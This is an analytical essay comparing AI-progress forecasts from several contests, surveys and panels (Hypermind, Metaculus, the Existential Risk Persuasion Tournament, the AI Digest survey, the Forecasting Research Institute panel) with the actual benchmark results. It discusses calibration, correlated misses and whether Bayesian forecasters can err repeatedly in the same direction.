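Since 2021, several organisations have asked people to give probabilities for AI results that became known a few months or years later. Comparing the forecasts with the outcomes helps show whether forecasters' intervals were too narrow or centred in the wrong place. This tests misspecified Bayesian updating only indirectly, because most forecasters used judgement. A forecaster who chooses an interval by judgement may have no explicit set of models to update, and can go wrong by overlooking a new result or misreading the question.

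### Two early contests

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, began commissioning forecasts in August 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave a full probability distribution for the best score of any AI system on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

The best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasts. Progress on a video benchmark was somewhat faster than predicted, and progress in classifying deliberately altered images was somewhat slower.

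Hypermind's interface limited how wide forecasters could make their distributions, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but probably doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, was 90% confident that the MATH result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to predict the MATH score for 2026 using a tool without that limit. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

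The MATH result came from one system, Google's Minerva, whose developers announced it on the date the forecasts were for. A day earlier the record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high. One outcome is not enough to tell whether the forecasters' intervals were too narrow or their central estimate was too low.

Hypermind's forecasts for June 2023, which closed in August 2022, did better on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far above the forecast. The MMLU error looks avoidable, because Hypermind's median was 72.5%, and Steinhardt had pointed out in July 2022 that combining two existing systems would already score 74.2%. His own forecasts from that month did well, with the results at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about equally well.

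Metaculus also ran a larger tournament, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. He found that the forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors offset each other, so he found no bias when he pooled all the questions.

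The pooled test could also have missed intervals that were too narrow. Prieto found that when a forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th percentiles. If half of the forecasts were too optimistic, at least 25% of all results would fall below the 10th percentile, rather than the 10% expected from calibrated forecasts. With 69 questions, Prieto's test detects only discrepancies of about 16 percentage points or more.

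Prieto doubts that every question measured AI progress. The computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers published in six months may depend on conference deadlines. The forecasts beat a flat distribution over the permitted range about 70% of the time, but scored worse on average than forecasts on the site's other numerical questions. Metaculus analyzed all its AI questions in 2023 and found that its forecasts clearly outperformed naive baselines.

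### Four missed questions and one possible surprise

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people, some experts on particular risks and others "superforecasters" with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. The table gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to four AI outcomes that happened.

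| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities would give about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and multiplying the experts' would give about 1 in 500. But all four depend on how good large language models became. If a single cause decided them all, the joint probability could be as high as the lowest figure in each column, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. In that case, the experts' record could be fairly ordinary bad luck. The superforecasters' record looks poor on either assumption, though far worse if the outcomes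 were independent.

Nobody knows how closely the errors on these questions were related. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the four questions would provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for ten AI releases.

A single unexpected result can also cause misses in several forecasting contests. In the tournament's opening stage, the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 at 55%, only slightly above what Minerva achieved in the summer of 2022. Most had not anticipated that result, and they raised their forecasts in the final stage. The misses by Hypermind, Samotsvety and the superforecasters all reflect Minerva's result, so they are not independent failures.

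The tournament's participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they were not too cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air that year was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

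Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but did not clearly beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The rules' success is therefore weak evidence that trend extrapolation would have predicted the AI results. Forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so the record does not yet help to choose between forecasts for 2040 or 2100.

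### The AI Digest survey of 2025

In the AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast how AI would progress during 2025. Many were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their forecasts with the results. Some participants also gave 80% intervals, and the last column shows how many of these contained the result.

| Question | Level when forecast | Median forecast | Result | Coverage of 80% intervals |
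|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
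| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

Of the 906 intervals, 77% contained the result, close to the stated 80%. The share was 81% for the five benchmarks and 65% for revenue and public concern. This suggests the forecasters' intervals for benchmarks were about the right width. But the 906 intervals are for only seven outcomes, so the figures could have been quite different in another year. Only 35–39% of the people who answered each question gave a valid interval, and they may have been more careful than the rest. The share for OSWorld may also be out of date, because Epoch AI raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

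The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, yet nearly a quarter of the intervals missed the result, because individuals' intervals were too narrow for how widely their forecasts were scattered. The median forecast for revenue was about half the actual figure, which suggests the forecasts were centred too low. Five of the seven medians were too low and two were too high. A split at least that uneven would occur 45% of the time by chance, so the directions alone don't show a general bias.

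Epoch AI considered whether an outdated starting figure made the revenue forecasts too low. The survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the three companies' combined figure had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple annually. Tripling that year-end figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the result, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

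FrontierMath also provides a rare record of forecasters changing their minds. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the highest reported score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. OpenAI had measured the 25% itself, and Epoch AI's test of o3 gave 18.7%. Discounting the announcement a little would have improved the forecasts, but ignoring it would have led to a larger error.

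The participants' written explanations show that many of the forecasts were informal. Some predictions for RE-Bench exceeded 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on its tasks. On Cybench, some participants stressed how hard the tasks were without extrapolating earlier results, and others thought AI companies would avoid publicising strong hacking skills. These errors are weak evidence of how a formal posterior would have behaved. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a repeat of the survey, which will add another set of outcomes.

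### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel that regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In a round that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the round closed, years earlier than predicted.

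A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the relevant set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the forecast of 14% corresponds to about two. A system with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of the 15 about 5% of the time. The record is also the best result from many systems, so it probably includes some luck. The forecast was too low for the question as asked, but the miss is weaker evidence about the systems' ability than the percentages suggest.

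Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel next forecast METR's longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when forecasting began. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The public's median was already too low, and the other two left little room for growth in the remaining seven and a half months.

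The experts' median forecast implies a doubling time of about 216 days, counting from the start of the survey. METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025 was 212 days. The experts' figure is close to what someone would get by extending the long-run trend and ignoring the faster growth since 2024, though they may have reached it in some other way.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for METR's 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, which was also close to the long-run trend. In the footnotes to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she calculates what different doubling times would have implied, starting from five hours in January. The 2019–2025 rate gives 16 hours, METR's original figure for growth since 2024 gives 43, and the rate for 2025 alone gives 54. Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, now thinks she should have used only the previous year's rate. But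 one bad miss is weak evidence for that rule, because a trend estimated over a shorter period is based on fewer systems and is noisier.

Participants in a small play-money market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025), gave about a 15% chance that the best 50% time horizon would be 16 hours or more. In May, METR estimated that the Mythos preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. Outcomes given a 15% chance are not rare, so this result counts only slightly against the market's forecast.

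These forecasts share both a method and an outcome. One system, the Mythos preview, accounts for both the panel's likely miss and the market's surprise. If Anthropic had postponed the preview or METR had tested it later, both groups' forecasts would have looked more accurate in May.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. He includes his own March 2025 article among the forecasts that were too low. AI company leaders were too optimistic, but he considers them only slightly so because things they expected within six months took six to 18 months, which is up to three times as long.

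The direction of the error also depends on what people are forecasting. Progress has been slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario, though Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later raised their estimate from 65% to about 75% of the predicted pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart have also been too high for real research tasks. A forecaster who moves every date earlier because benchmark progress was faster than expected could make forecasts of useful work less accurate.

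### Finding narrow intervals before the outcome

In 2025, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini collected 90% intervals for questions about AI. On some questions, the intervals were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer could fall within more than half of them, which showed overconfidence before the results were known.

This finding doesn't depend on the outcome, so an outcome that surprised the whole group can't explain it. It also doesn't show whether the group was too optimistic or too pessimistic. Some of the scatter may come from people reading a question differently, but under any single reading, far fewer than 90% of the intervals could have been right.

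In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and disagreement between experts each made up about half of the total variation (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). If both are normally distributed with the same spread, an expert's 80% interval contains the true value 80% of the time only if the average forecast is always exactly right. If the average typically misses the true value by as much as one expert's forecast differs from the average, the interval contains the true value only about 64% of the time.

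An expert on such a panel should therefore report a wider interval after seeing how much the others disagree. Averaging the experts' whole distributions widens the interval automatically, giving a spread 1.4 times that of a typical expert's distribution.

### Can a rational forecaster keep missing on the same side?

Professional forecasts of interest rates and economic growth show a similar pattern. They are biased, and one error helps to predict the next. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024) argue in *Learning about the Long Run* that forecasters need not be irrational to make these errors, because they don't know the process that generates the data and have to learn about it. The paper shows that Bayesian learners can make all the best-known errors of this kind.

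Bayesian learning is fast in simple models but can be very slow when lasting changes are mixed with temporary ones, because a few good or bad years are weak evidence about the long run. Suppose each measurement of AI's growth rate contains temporary noise with a standard deviation of 1, while the forecaster believes the lasting rate drifts by steps with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The best forecast under those beliefs moves less than a tenth of the way towards each new measurement. If the lasting rate then rises by 1 and stays there, the forecaster needs seven measurements to close half the gap. Throughout that time the forecasts will tend to be too low, even though the forecaster applies Bayes' rule correctly.

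A rise of 1 is ten times the typical step, so the forecaster's model gave it almost no probability. Someone who had allowed for occasional large jumps, as a switching rule does, would have caught up sooner. The same run of errors can therefore reflect both rational updating and a misspecified model. If the forecaster is right about how much growth rates drift, errors will cancel out across many separate trends, though not within a single trend.

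In slides from 2022, Farmer and colleagues also warn that errors that look predictable in hindsight need not be "obvious" mistakes that people could easily have fixed at the time. For example, Cotra's one-year rule looks sensible now because growth stayed fast, but if growth had slowed in 2026, the seven-year trend would have looked like the prudent choice.

The pace of AI progress may also have changed while people were forecasting it. If METR's estimate of a speed-up at Anthropic is correct, forecasts based on older data would be too low. Mother Jones quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is "hard to say exactly how much". At most, the estimate shows that the pace changed, not how much probability a careful forecaster should have given to that change beforehand.

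To distinguish slow but rational learning from overconfidence, researchers would need full probability distributions for many unrelated trends. A rational learner who understands how such trends behave can miss in the same direction for years in AI, but their 80% intervals should contain the truth about 80% of the time across many fields. An overconfident forecaster's intervals would contain it less often. The panel published only medians for its 2026 horizon forecasts, which are not enough to tell the two apart. Reliably distinguishing 80% coverage from 70% takes about 110 independent questions, and the AI Digest survey has interval data on seven that are not fully independent.

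Repeated forecasts of the same event would provide further evidence on whether forecasters update too slowly. Rational forecasters cannot expect their next revision to be upward, since they would already have raised the forecast. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. One upward revision is a normal response to surprising news. Slow updating would be the better explanation if the same people kept revising upwards and forecasters in unrelated fields also kept revising in the same direction as before.

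To test whether the errors were avoidable, researchers could also publish simple forecasting rules in advance and compare their predictions with experts' forecasts for several years. One rule might extend the last year's growth, and another the growth since 2019. If a rule consistently beat the experts using the same information, that would show the experts could have done better at the time.
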